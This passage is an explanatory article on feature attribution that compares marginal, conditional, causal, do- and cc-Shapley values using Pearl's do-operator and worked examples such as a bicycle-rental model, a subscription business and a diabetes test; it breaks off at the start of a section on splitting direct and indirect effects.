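# Why a model predicts an outcome and what causes it to predict it: direct and total effects of features

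## Predictions, causal graphs and interventions

A predictive model is a formula that uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate an unknown quantity, called the outcome. The estimate is the model's prediction. For example, a bank's model may use an applicant's income and debts to estimate the probability of default. Modern models can contain millions of fitted numbers, so reading the formula rarely reveals why one case got a higher prediction than another. Feature attribution, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, tries to explain predictions by giving each feature a share of the prediction.

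A feature can affect a model's prediction in two ways. It has a direct effect if the model uses it, so that changing its value changes the prediction even when all other features stay the same. It has an indirect effect if changing it in the world changes other features that the model uses. The total effect combines the two. Some attribution methods count only direct effects and others count both, so they can rank the same features differently.

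### A model of bicycle rentals

Suppose a company predicts each day's bicycle rentals from two features, season and temperature, and season affects temperature. The fitted formula uses only temperature, because season did not improve the fit once temperature was included. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to compare attribution methods. The paper uses letters for the strengths of the two relationships; here we set them to 0.8 and 100.

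Season is a number that is low in winter and high in summer. Both features are on a standardised scale, which means that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. Then:

expected temperature = 0.8 × season

prediction, relative to the average prediction = 100 × temperature

A day that is one unit colder than average therefore gets a prediction 100 bicycles below average.

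Suppose season changes from its average of 0 to −1, towards winter. If we change only the season input to the model and leave the temperature input alone, the prediction doesn't change, because the formula has no term for season. If the season itself changes, the expected temperature falls to −0.8 as a result, and the expected prediction falls by 80.

Both answers are correct, because the direct effect of season on the prediction is 0 and the total effect is −80. The answers differ because a feature is a fact about the world, while a model input is the number that someone types into the model for that feature. On an ordinary day the two have the same value, so they are easy to confuse.

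### Causal graphs

The −80 depends on the assumption that season changes temperature and is not merely correlated with it. This assumption is not in the company's formula. Researchers write down such assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B directly.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the theory of these graphs. As Pearl (2019) explains in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, each variable gets its value from a function of other variables and of some unobserved disturbance, and an arrow runs from A to B exactly when A is one of the arguments of B's function. The bicycle example has three functions:

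season = U₁

temperature = 0.8 × season + U₂

prediction = 100 × temperature

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that matters, such as a passing cold front. They average 0 and are independent of each other. The graph is season → temperature → prediction.

Probabilities alone cannot determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph. In Pearl's example, a record of how often fire and smoke occur together fits an arrow in either direction equally well. People draw the arrow from fire to smoke because they know that putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke doesn't put out the fire. Similarly, weather records show that season and temperature vary together, but it takes knowledge of astronomy to tell which affects the other.

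A causal graph expresses its assumptions through the arrows it leaves out, as Pearl (2018) notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The bicycle graph has no arrow directly from season to the prediction and none from temperature to season. Anyone who has the formula can confirm the first absence by checking that it contains no term for season. The second is a claim about the world, and such claims can easily be wrong for less familiar pairs of features.

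Temperature is a mediator in this graph, a variable through which an indirect effect passes. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses a graph with both. Season affects whether it rains and whether a lawn sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Wetness is a mediator between season and slipperiness. Season is a confounder of rain and sprinkler use. Neither affects the other, but they vary together because it rains less and people water more in dry months.

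According to *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, comparing cases that share the same value of a third variable blocks the non-causal link between two variables if the third is a common cause, but masks the effect under study if it is a mediator. On days with the same temperature, the bicycle model returns the same prediction in every season, so an analyst who compared only such days would miss the −80.

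A variable can be a confounder for one pair of variables but not for another. For example, if summer brings holidaymakers who rent bicycles whatever the weather, season would confound temperature and the outcome, which is the actual number of bicycles rented. It would not confound temperature and the prediction, because season affects the prediction only through temperature.

### Seeing and doing

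Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where we observe x. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside. The shop can't predict the effect of doubling its price from its records alone, because earlier price rises took place under other market conditions and customers may react differently this time. Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern what would have happened in a case where we know what did happen, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

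Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Passive observations alone therefore cannot establish the effect of an intervention, however many there are, but they often can when combined with a causal graph.

The do-operator makes the idea of setting a variable exact. In Pearl (2012), *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, do(X = x) means deleting the function that normally determines X, putting the constant x in its place and keeping every other function as it was. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. For do(temperature = −1) the bicycle example becomes:

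season = U₁

temperature = −1

prediction = 100 × temperature

Setting the temperature to −1 does not change the line for season, because cooling the air does not change the time of year. The expected season is therefore still 0. If we instead observe a temperature of −1, the day is probably a winter day. Since both features have the same spread, a straight-line estimate of season from temperature also has a slope of 0.8, which gives an expected season of −0.8.

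In terms of probabilities, the joint probability of a season and a temperature before any intervention is P(season) × P(temperature | season). The intervention do(temperature = −1) removes the factor P(temperature | season), because temperature no longer responds to season, and leaves P(season) unchanged. In Pearl's lawn example, someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just turned the sprinkler on may infer neither.

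| What happens | Expected season | Expected temperature | Expected prediction, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes season = −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −80 |
| Something sets season to −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −80 |
| Someone observes temperature = −1 | −0.8 | −1 | −100 |
| Something sets temperature to −1 | 0 | −1 | −100 |
| Someone types −1 as the season input only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Observing season and intervening on it give the same row. No arrow points into season and it shares no cause with temperature, so winter days show what changing the season to winter would do. For temperature the rows differ, but the prediction is the same in both because this formula doesn't use season.

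Nobody can set the season, and several critics of Pearl's framework have objected that do(X = x) has no clear meaning for a variable that no experimenter controls. Pearl (2019) replies in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that the expression describes an ideal intervention that sets X and leaves all other relationships unaltered. His main example is cholesterol, which no doctor can set directly but many diets change. Suppose that a diet changes cholesterol by a and that each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b. If the diet works in no other way, its effect on life expectancy is a × b. Knowing b is useful even to someone who cares only about diets, because if b is 0, no diet can lengthen life by changing cholesterol. Pearl adds that such claims can be tested indirectly, for instance by checking whether the data show the independences that the graph implies.

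This answer works well for cholesterol but slightly less well for season, which no policy changes. Still, do(season = −1) can represent a comparison between winter and an average time of year. Observing a season and setting it by intervention give the same distribution, so we can estimate this comparison from data on real winter days.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

With the do-operator in hand, the three kinds of effect have exact definitions. Let X be the variable that changes, from a reference value x₀ to a new value x₁. Let M be the mediator and Y the result, which in the bicycle example is the prediction. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes the total effect to be what a randomised experiment on X would measure:

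total effect = E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all cases. The mediator can change in response to X here, so the number includes all of X's effect on Y.

A direct effect requires holding the mediator still, and there is more than one place to hold it. The controlled direct effect fixes it at some chosen value m for everyone:

controlled direct effect = E[Y | do(X = x₁, M = m)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀, M = m)]

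The natural direct effect leaves the mediator, case by case, at whatever value it had before X changed. Write M(x₀) for the value that M takes when X is x₀, and Y(x, m) for the value that Y takes when X is x and M is m. Then:

natural direct effect = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. X stays at its reference value, and the mediator takes the value that it would have had if X had changed:

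natural indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

In the bicycle example, changing season from 0 to −1 has a total effect of −80. The controlled direct effect is 0 at every temperature, and the natural direct effect is also 0, because the formula's output doesn't change when temperature is fixed. The indirect effect is −80, which is the change in the expected prediction when season stays at 0 but temperature takes the values it would have had at season −1. Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

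Direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, but they need not do so in other models. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when a doctor gives him the drug. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Giving the drug cures the patient, so the total effect is a full recovery. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at the level he would take without the drug. It is zero, because he would take no aspirin and the drug doesn't work without it. The natural indirect effect is also zero, because the cure comes entirely from the combination and aspirin does nothing without the drug. The controlled direct effect is a full recovery if the doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose and zero if the doctor allows none. A report of a direct effect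 in a nonlinear model therefore has to state the value at which the mediator (here, aspirin) was held.

Whether the direct or the total effect is more useful depends on the purpose of the analysis. Pearl discusses an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in question are to become pregnant. Its direct effect is more useful for scientific explanation because it is a biological relationship that carries over from one society to another. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug gives people headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A health service needs the total effect to decide whether to use the drug, given people's current aspirin habits. To decide whether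 patients should take aspirin during the treatment, it needs the drug's direct effect with aspirin and without.

Measuring a natural direct effect in people is hard because it would require observing the same patients both treated and untreated, with the same aspirin intake each time. For a model's prediction, anyone can make the equivalent comparison by running the formula twice on the same day's figures and changing only the season entry. The indirect effect, however, depends on how the temperature would respond to the season, which can't be learned by running the formula.

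### Shapley values

Real models have many features, which often work in combination, and people who want a prediction explained usually want each feature's share of it, with the shares adding up to the prediction. The most common way to calculate these shares comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In feature attribution, the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

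The procedure starts from knowing nothing about the case and adds the features' actual values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction that occurs when its value comes in. Because that change can depend on what came in earlier, the procedure goes through every possible order and takes the average. Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S have their actual values. With two features there are two orders, season first or temperature first, and the Shapley values are:

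φ(season) = ½ [v(season) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(temperature)]

φ(temperature) = ½ [v(temperature) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(season)]

The two lines add up to v(both) − v(none), the prediction minus the average prediction. With n features, the feature's contribution after a set S gets the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before it. The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a feature that never changes v gets 0, and two features that always change v equally get equal shares. Heskes and colleagues point out that Shapley's rule is the only one that has these properties and is also linear, meaning that the values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' values.

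All of these properties take v as given, so what a Shapley value means depends on how v is defined. In the bicycle example, only v(season) is open to dispute. Relative to the average prediction, v(none) is 0, and v(both) and v(temperature) each equal 100 times the day's temperature, since the formula uses nothing else. The value v(season) is the expected prediction when season is −1 and the temperature is missing. The formula needs a temperature, so we have to choose which temperatures to average over. Temperatures from the whole year average 0 and give v(season) = 0, while winter temperatures average −0.8 and give −80. Season's Shapley value is half of v(season), so this choice determines whether season gets any credit.

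There are three common choices, and each gives its name to a version of the Shapley value:

- Marginal: the missing features come from their usual distribution, whatever the known ones are, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional: the missing features come from cases that resemble the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S].
- Causal: the missing features come from the distribution that would follow an intervention on the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)].

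Here f is the model's formula, x_S is the actual values of the features in S, and X_rest is the missing features. The marginal version captures only direct effects, because setting one feature in it does not change the others. The causal version captures both direct and indirect effects.

In the bicycle example, the conditional and causal versions give the same result because observing the season and setting it lead to the same distribution of temperatures. The two versions differ in a second example from Heskes and colleagues. A hotel has the same two features available for predicting its occupancy, but its formula uses only season. Suppose the prediction, relative to average, is 100 times season, and only the temperature, −1, is known. The conditional version gives an expected prediction of −80, because a cold day suggests winter, when predictions are low. The causal version gives 0, because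 making a day colder does not change its season.

| Version | Bicycle model: v(season) at season = −1 | Hotel model: v(temperature) at temperature = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −80 | −80 |
| Causal | −80 | 0 |

SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, has an option that users call "interventional". It usually computes the marginal version, although the name suggests the causal one to a reader who has just learned about the do-operator. The name makes sense if the intervention is on the model's inputs rather than on the features in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) applies the do-operator to the inputs, which are the numbers that enter the formula. Changing the input for season leaves the other inputs as they were, so this intervention gives exactly the marginal v(S). Heskes and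 colleagues apply the operator to the features in the world, where temperature responds to season, and they chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already in use. The two groups disagree about which of these interventions an explanation should describe. For the bicycle company, a report labelled "interventional SHAP" will normally give season a value of 0 on every day of the year.

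## Choosing between the model's inputs and the features of the world

An analyst who wants a prediction explained has to choose a question before calculating anything. For the bicycle company there are three:

- Which inputs does the formula respond to? It responds only to the temperature input.
- Which changes in the world would change the prediction? A change of temperature would, and so would a change of season, because season affects temperature.
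- Which changes in the world would change the outcome, the number of bicycles that people actually rent? Nobody can answer this from the formula alone.

The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose the company had no thermometer and predicted rentals from ice-cream sales at a nearby kiosk. A half-price offer at the kiosk would raise ice-cream sales and therefore the prediction, but it wouldn't make more people rent bicycles.

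Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features. The survey argues that it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods start from different assumptions about what a feature's importance is.

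### Intervening on the inputs

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined v(S) with the conditional distribution of the missing features. That distribution is hard to estimate, so their software used the marginal one as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this search was a mistake because the marginal version was already the right definition.

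Their argument rests on the distinction between features and inputs. With the inputs written separately, the bicycle example has five lines instead of three:

season = U₁

temperature = 0.8 × season + U₂

season input = season

temperature input = temperature

prediction = 100 × temperature input

The intervention do(season input = −1) replaces only the third line, so the expected prediction doesn't change. In general, setting the inputs in S cuts them off from their features, while the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves:

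E[prediction | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the marginal v(S). It requires no knowledge of how seasons affect temperatures, only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any prediction program.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional values using the formula f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, so the average prediction is ½. For x = (1, 1), the prediction is 1, and the difference of ½ from the average has to be divided between the features.

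| Version | v(none) | v(feature 1) | v(feature 2) | v(both) | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only in v(feature 2). If we learn that feature 2 is 1, we know that feature 1 is also 1, so the expected prediction is 1. If we set the second input to 1 and draw the first from its usual distribution, the first is 1 only half the time, so the expected prediction is ½. The conditional share of feature 2 is therefore ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼, and its marginal share is ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

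The ¼ is consistent with the rule that a feature gets 0 if it never changes v, because feature 2 changes v in the conditional version, even though it never changes f. Janzing and colleagues reply that users care about f.

Causal Shapley values depend on why the two features are always equal, which the example doesn't specify. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 in the world makes the prediction 1, and the causal values are ¼ each. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or if something else causes both, the causal values are ½ and 0. The example is therefore a good objection to conditional values, which are ¼ each in all of these cases, but not to causal values.

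A drawback of marginal values is that calculating v(feature 2) requires evaluating f at (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a complex model may return almost any value for a case unlike those in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of someone under 16 who holds a driver's licence. Rozenfeld still prefers marginal values, and regards such cases as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can often reduce.

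Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear formulas, f(x) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ. They took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct share of feature j, since these terms add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Their simulations used normally distributed features, either three with one coefficient set to 0 or ten with three coefficients set to 0. Marginal values came closer to these shares than conditional values did, and were especially precise for features with a coefficient of 0. The researchers then picked four features at random from smartphone sensor data and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They repeated this 1,000 times, and marginal values again did better.

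These experiments can't show which definition is better, because the share assumed to be correct is a direct effect. For a linear formula, the exact marginal Shapley value equals that share, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), so any error comes from estimation. By this standard, a method that credited season for its effect on temperature would count as wrong.

### Intervening on the features

Heskes and colleagues follow Janzing's argument until it distinguishes the model's inputs from the features of the world. In the five lines above, their do(season = −1) replaces the first line instead of the third, so the expected prediction falls by 80.

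Their main objection to marginal values is that these values leave out root causes, which act mostly through other features. They give the example of genetic markers. Suppose a gene raises cholesterol, and a model that predicts heart disease uses cholesterol but not the gene. The gene's marginal value is then 0 for every patient, even those whose high predicted risk is largely due to it.

Heskes and colleagues also appeal to norm theory from psychology, according to which people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. They imagine two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal values explain both predictions in the same way, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

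For example, if a winter day (season = −1) and a summer day (season = 1) both have an average temperature of 0, the bicycle model makes the average prediction for both.

| Day | Marginal value of season | Marginal value of temperature | Causal value of season | Causal value of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 0 | −40 | +40 |
| Summer | 0 | 0 | +40 | −40 |

The causal values for the winter day show that unusually warm weather made up for a bad season. Many people would find this more informative than two zeros, but that is an empirical claim that Heskes and colleagues leave to future user studies.

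Both groups calculate the effects of interventions, so both give causal explanations. "Why did the model predict this?" and "What caused the model to predict this?" are both causal questions, and each could be about the formula alone or about a larger system that includes the weather. A programmer who asks why Tuesday's prediction is so low probably wants to know about the formula, while the manager of the bicycle company may accept "it is January" as an explanation.

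To include the weather, the analyst needs a causal graph, and any mistake in it affects the results. Even with the graph, the answer is about the prediction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which proposes another way to count direct and indirect effects on a model's output, explicitly distinguishes its goal of explaining single predictions from estimating causal effects in a population.

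### Conditional values as effects and as evidence

Conditional values do not describe an intervention on either system. In another example, from *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), learning that someone has a degree changes our estimate of their age, but awarding them a degree doesn't change their age.

Rozenfeld shows what conditional values do when there are two features. Suppose that feature 1 affects feature 2 and that we give the cause all the credit for its indirect effect. The shares are then:

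φ₁ = v(1) − v(none), φ₂ = v(both) − v(1)

If feature 2 affects feature 1 instead, they are:

φ₁ = v(both) − v(2), φ₂ = v(2) − v(none)

The conditional Shapley values are the average of these two results. Using them therefore means treating each feature as a cause of the other, even if the two only share a common cause. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach confuses correlation with causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated.

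This is convincing if we read a conditional value as an effect, but less so if we only want to know how much we can learn about the prediction from each fact. In the hotel example, a cold day is good evidence that the predicted occupancy is low, even though the cold doesn't lower it.

Researchers still disagree about which version is the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field and does not consider marginal values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use the marginal version and studies only that version.

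### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, co-wrote the paper. It recommends marginal values for people who want to know how one particular formula behaves ("true to the model") and conditional values for people who care about the relationships that the formula was meant to capture ("true to the data").

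Chen and colleagues predicted whether people in a US health survey would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal value of BMI was 0 for everyone, but its conditional values were not, because BMI is correlated with features the model used.

Their main example of being true to the model is a bank that decides on loans. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking to set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking gave credit to some features that the model hardly used, so changing them had little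 effect.

This test changes the chosen inputs and leaves the others as they were, so it measures which inputs the formula responds to, and marginal values were almost certain to do best on it. The result is less informative about real applicants, whose debts may change when their income does, so advice to them needs to draw on more than this ranking.

As an example of being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They then fitted a lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to 0, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Ranking by conditional values placed more of the 40 genes at or above each position than ranking by marginal values did.

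This is probably because a lasso model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong one, marginal values give that gene all the credit, while conditional values spread the credit over the group, which includes the true cause. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by using marginal values with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours.

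Spreading credit over a group of genes makes a biologist less likely to miss a cause, but it doesn't show which genes are causes. To find that out, we have to ask how changing a gene's activity would affect the drug response itself.

### From the prediction to the outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define Shapley values for this question. They replace the model's prediction f(X) with the outcome Y:

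v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same, and they call the results do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a model, these are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. Janzing and Blöbaum, who had defended marginal values in 2019, also co-wrote this paper. The two papers are consistent because the earlier one is about the behaviour of an algorithm, while this one is about effects in the world.

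Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure with four properties:

- The contributions add up to the expected outcome when someone sets all the features to their actual values, measured relative to the average outcome.
- A feature gets 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whichever other features someone has also set.
- Two features get equal contributions if setting either one always has the same effect.
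- The contributions of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

Computing do-Shapley values requires either experiments or a causal graph combined with data, and it can take up to 2ⁿ separate causal estimates for n features.

*FADO* (2026), which trains a neural network to estimate such effects from tables of data, makes the same distinction under other names. Predictive attribution concerns whether a feature helps to predict the outcome, and causal attribution concerns what manipulating the feature would do. Scientists often want causal attribution, because they are studying nature and the model is only a tool.

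### A simulated subscription business

The SHAP documentation warns users not to confuse the two. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train a model on eight features to predict who will renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of each feature on renewal.

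According to SHAP, the three most important features are the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs the customer has reported. Customers who report more bugs get higher predictions, and customers with larger discounts get lower ones. A manager who took these patterns as effects on renewal would conclude that withdrawing discounts and introducing more bugs would increase renewals.

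The explanation is how much the customer needs the product, which is not one of the model's inputs. Customers who need it a lot use it more, run into and report more bugs, and usually renew. The sales team gives larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers often leave anyway.

| Feature | Relationship in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
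|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Need for the product affects both |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Need for the product affects both |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades affect both |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Other interactions with the customer carry part of the effect |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | No important difference |

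The advertising row differs from the first two because the model has access to both confounders, usage and the time since the last upgrade. The model still gives advertising a positive effect because the training procedure favours simple models and advertising spending summarises the other two features. The model gets the economy's effect right because, in the simulation, the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal.

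Sales calls illustrate the difference between direct and total effects. A call makes renewal more likely partly by leading to further interactions. Because those interactions are also a feature in the model, the model attributes much of the call's effect to them. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model with sales calls as the only feature, the estimated effect of calls was much closer to the true total effect.

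They also tried double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. It predicts both advertising spending and renewal from the other features, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. With this method, they correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). But they wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the method can't adjust for a need that wasn't measured. Dillon and colleagues recommend randomised experiments for such cases, or methods that use partly random variation in who gets a discount.

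Causal Shapley values for the prediction would not have prevented the mistake about bugs. Reporting a bug affects no other feature in this simulation, so its direct and total effects on the prediction are the same. If the company made the button for reporting bugs more visible, customers would report more bugs and the predictions would rise. Marginal and causal Shapley values would both describe that rise correctly. But renewals would stay the same, so the do-Shapley value of reported bugs is 0.

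A finance department can still use the original model to forecast revenue, as long as customers keep behaving as they did in the training data. A team that wants to raise renewals can apply Shapley's rule to possible actions instead of features. In *CAS* (2026), v(S) is the expected outcome for a given kind of customer when the company takes the actions in S and leaves the others at their baseline. The actions' shares are in units of the outcome and add up to the effect of taking all the actions together.

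### When a model's response reveals a cause

Sometimes an effect on the prediction does correspond to an effect on the outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions that guarantee this. They change one binary input from 0 to 1, keep the other inputs as they are, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. They prove that this average is different from 0 exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

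- the model gives exactly the right probability of the outcome for every combination of features;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.

An analyst does not need to know the causal relationships among the features, which is a major advantage. For example, a biologist may know that genes affect the production of a protein without knowing how the genes affect each other. But the result covers only direct causes, so season gets 0 in the bicycle model even if it strongly affects rentals through temperature.

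The first condition can easily fail, as it does in the advertising example. Once we know a customer's usage and last upgrade, advertising adds no information about renewal, so the predictions of a model with exactly the right probabilities would not depend on it. The actual model's predictions did depend on it, because of the model's bias toward simplicity.

Cheng and colleagues show that if a direct cause is unobserved but one of its own causes or effects is among the features, the model will respond to that feature instead. They accept either substitute when judging whether a model has picked up the right mechanism. Only the observed cause, however, is useful for choosing actions. In the subscription example, sales calls increase the need for the product, so making more calls would help, whereas reported bugs are only a sign of that need.

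Some features can also be false positives, neither direct causes nor substitutes for one. An analyst can detect some of these by their independence from the outcome, but others remain. If an unobserved direct cause has no observed cause or effect, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal reading.

Tests of the theory used random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. When every variable was observed, the features the models responded to matched the true direct causes almost perfectly. When two to six variables were unobserved but had observed substitutes, agreement was between about 84% and 99%. When six causes were unobserved and had no observed substitutes, agreement fell to between 69% and 74%, and the models' accuracy fell to between 63% and 68%. Low accuracy can therefore be a warning sign, but high accuracy doesn't prove that all the conditions hold, because a model can predict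 an outcome very well from its effects.

### Features that are effects of the outcome

Medical tests are a common case of this, because a disease usually causes its symptoms and not the reverse. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who should have come to a diabetes test without breakfast but ate one anyway. In their simulation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

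Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and is independent of breakfast. Given glucose and carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is about σ(0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a glucose level of 130, this is about 60% if the patient ate 50 units of carbohydrates, but 6% if the patient ate 70.

Conditional Shapley values for the outcome therefore give a large breakfast a negative contribution. A large breakfast could also explain the high glucose level, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The negative contribution doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider here, a variable with two causes. Among patients with the same value of a collider, its causes are usually correlated even if they are independent in the whole population.

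Do-Shapley values avoid this error, but they are 0 for both features, because neither breakfast nor glucose affects whether the patient has diabetes in this simulation. These values are correct as measures of effects, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative.

Martin and Haufe propose a mixture of observation and intervention for this purpose. Their cc-Shapley values use the ordinary Shapley weights, but the contribution of feature Xⱼ after a set S is:

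E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

We observe the feature under study and set the others by intervention. If we set the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so we learn nothing about diabetes from the size of the breakfast, which gets zero credit. Glucose still gets credit, and that credit is more precise when we know what the patient ate.

A second simulation shows that the error can also reverse the sign of a true cause's contribution. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values gave a high BMI a negative contribution to the probability of diabetes, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one.

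Looking at each feature alone is a simpler way to avoid colliders, but it misses combinations. Martin and Haufe use the outcome Y = X₁ × X₂, where the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Learning that X₁ = 1 raises the expected outcome from ¼ to ½, so each feature has some importance alone, although they state that it has none. Their statement would be right if the features were −1 or 1. Their broader point still holds, because if we already know that X₂ = 1, learning that X₁ = 1 raises the expected outcome by twice as much, from ½ to 1. Neither feature is a collider, so the cc-Shapley and conditional values agree. For the case (1, 1), each feature gets ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = ⅜.

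The cc-Shapley method has drawbacks. Its values generally don't add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Computing them requires a causal graph without hidden confounders and, for each feature, two fitted models for every set of other features. A high value for glucose means that the reading is good evidence of diabetes, not that lowering glucose would cure the disease, so a cc-Shapley value is not an effect.

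### Purposes and questions

| Purpose | Question to ask | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a formula, or checking whether it uses a certain input | Which inputs does the formula respond to? | Marginal Shapley values |
| Explaining how a person's or a day's circumstances led to a prediction | Which changes in the world would change the prediction? | Causal Shapley values |
| Finding the causes of a disease or another natural outcome | Which changes in the world would change the outcome? | do-Shapley values or experiments |
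| Choosing among a company's possible actions | How much would each action change the outcome? | Shapley values for actions, as in *CAS* |
| Diagnosing a condition from its symptoms | Which facts are evidence about the outcome? | cc-Shapley values |
| Forecasting revenue while behaviour stays the same | How accurate is the prediction on new cases? | Tests on new data, without any attribution |

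## Calculating direct, indirect and total effects on a small model

A causal Shapley value combines a feature's direct and indirect effects in one number. Heskes and colleagues also show how to separate these effects. With only two features, we can do the calculation by hand.

### Splitting a contribution into two parts

Suppose the Shapley procedure has already added the features in the set S and now adds feature i. Heskes and colleagues make this change in two steps, which gives three expected predictions:

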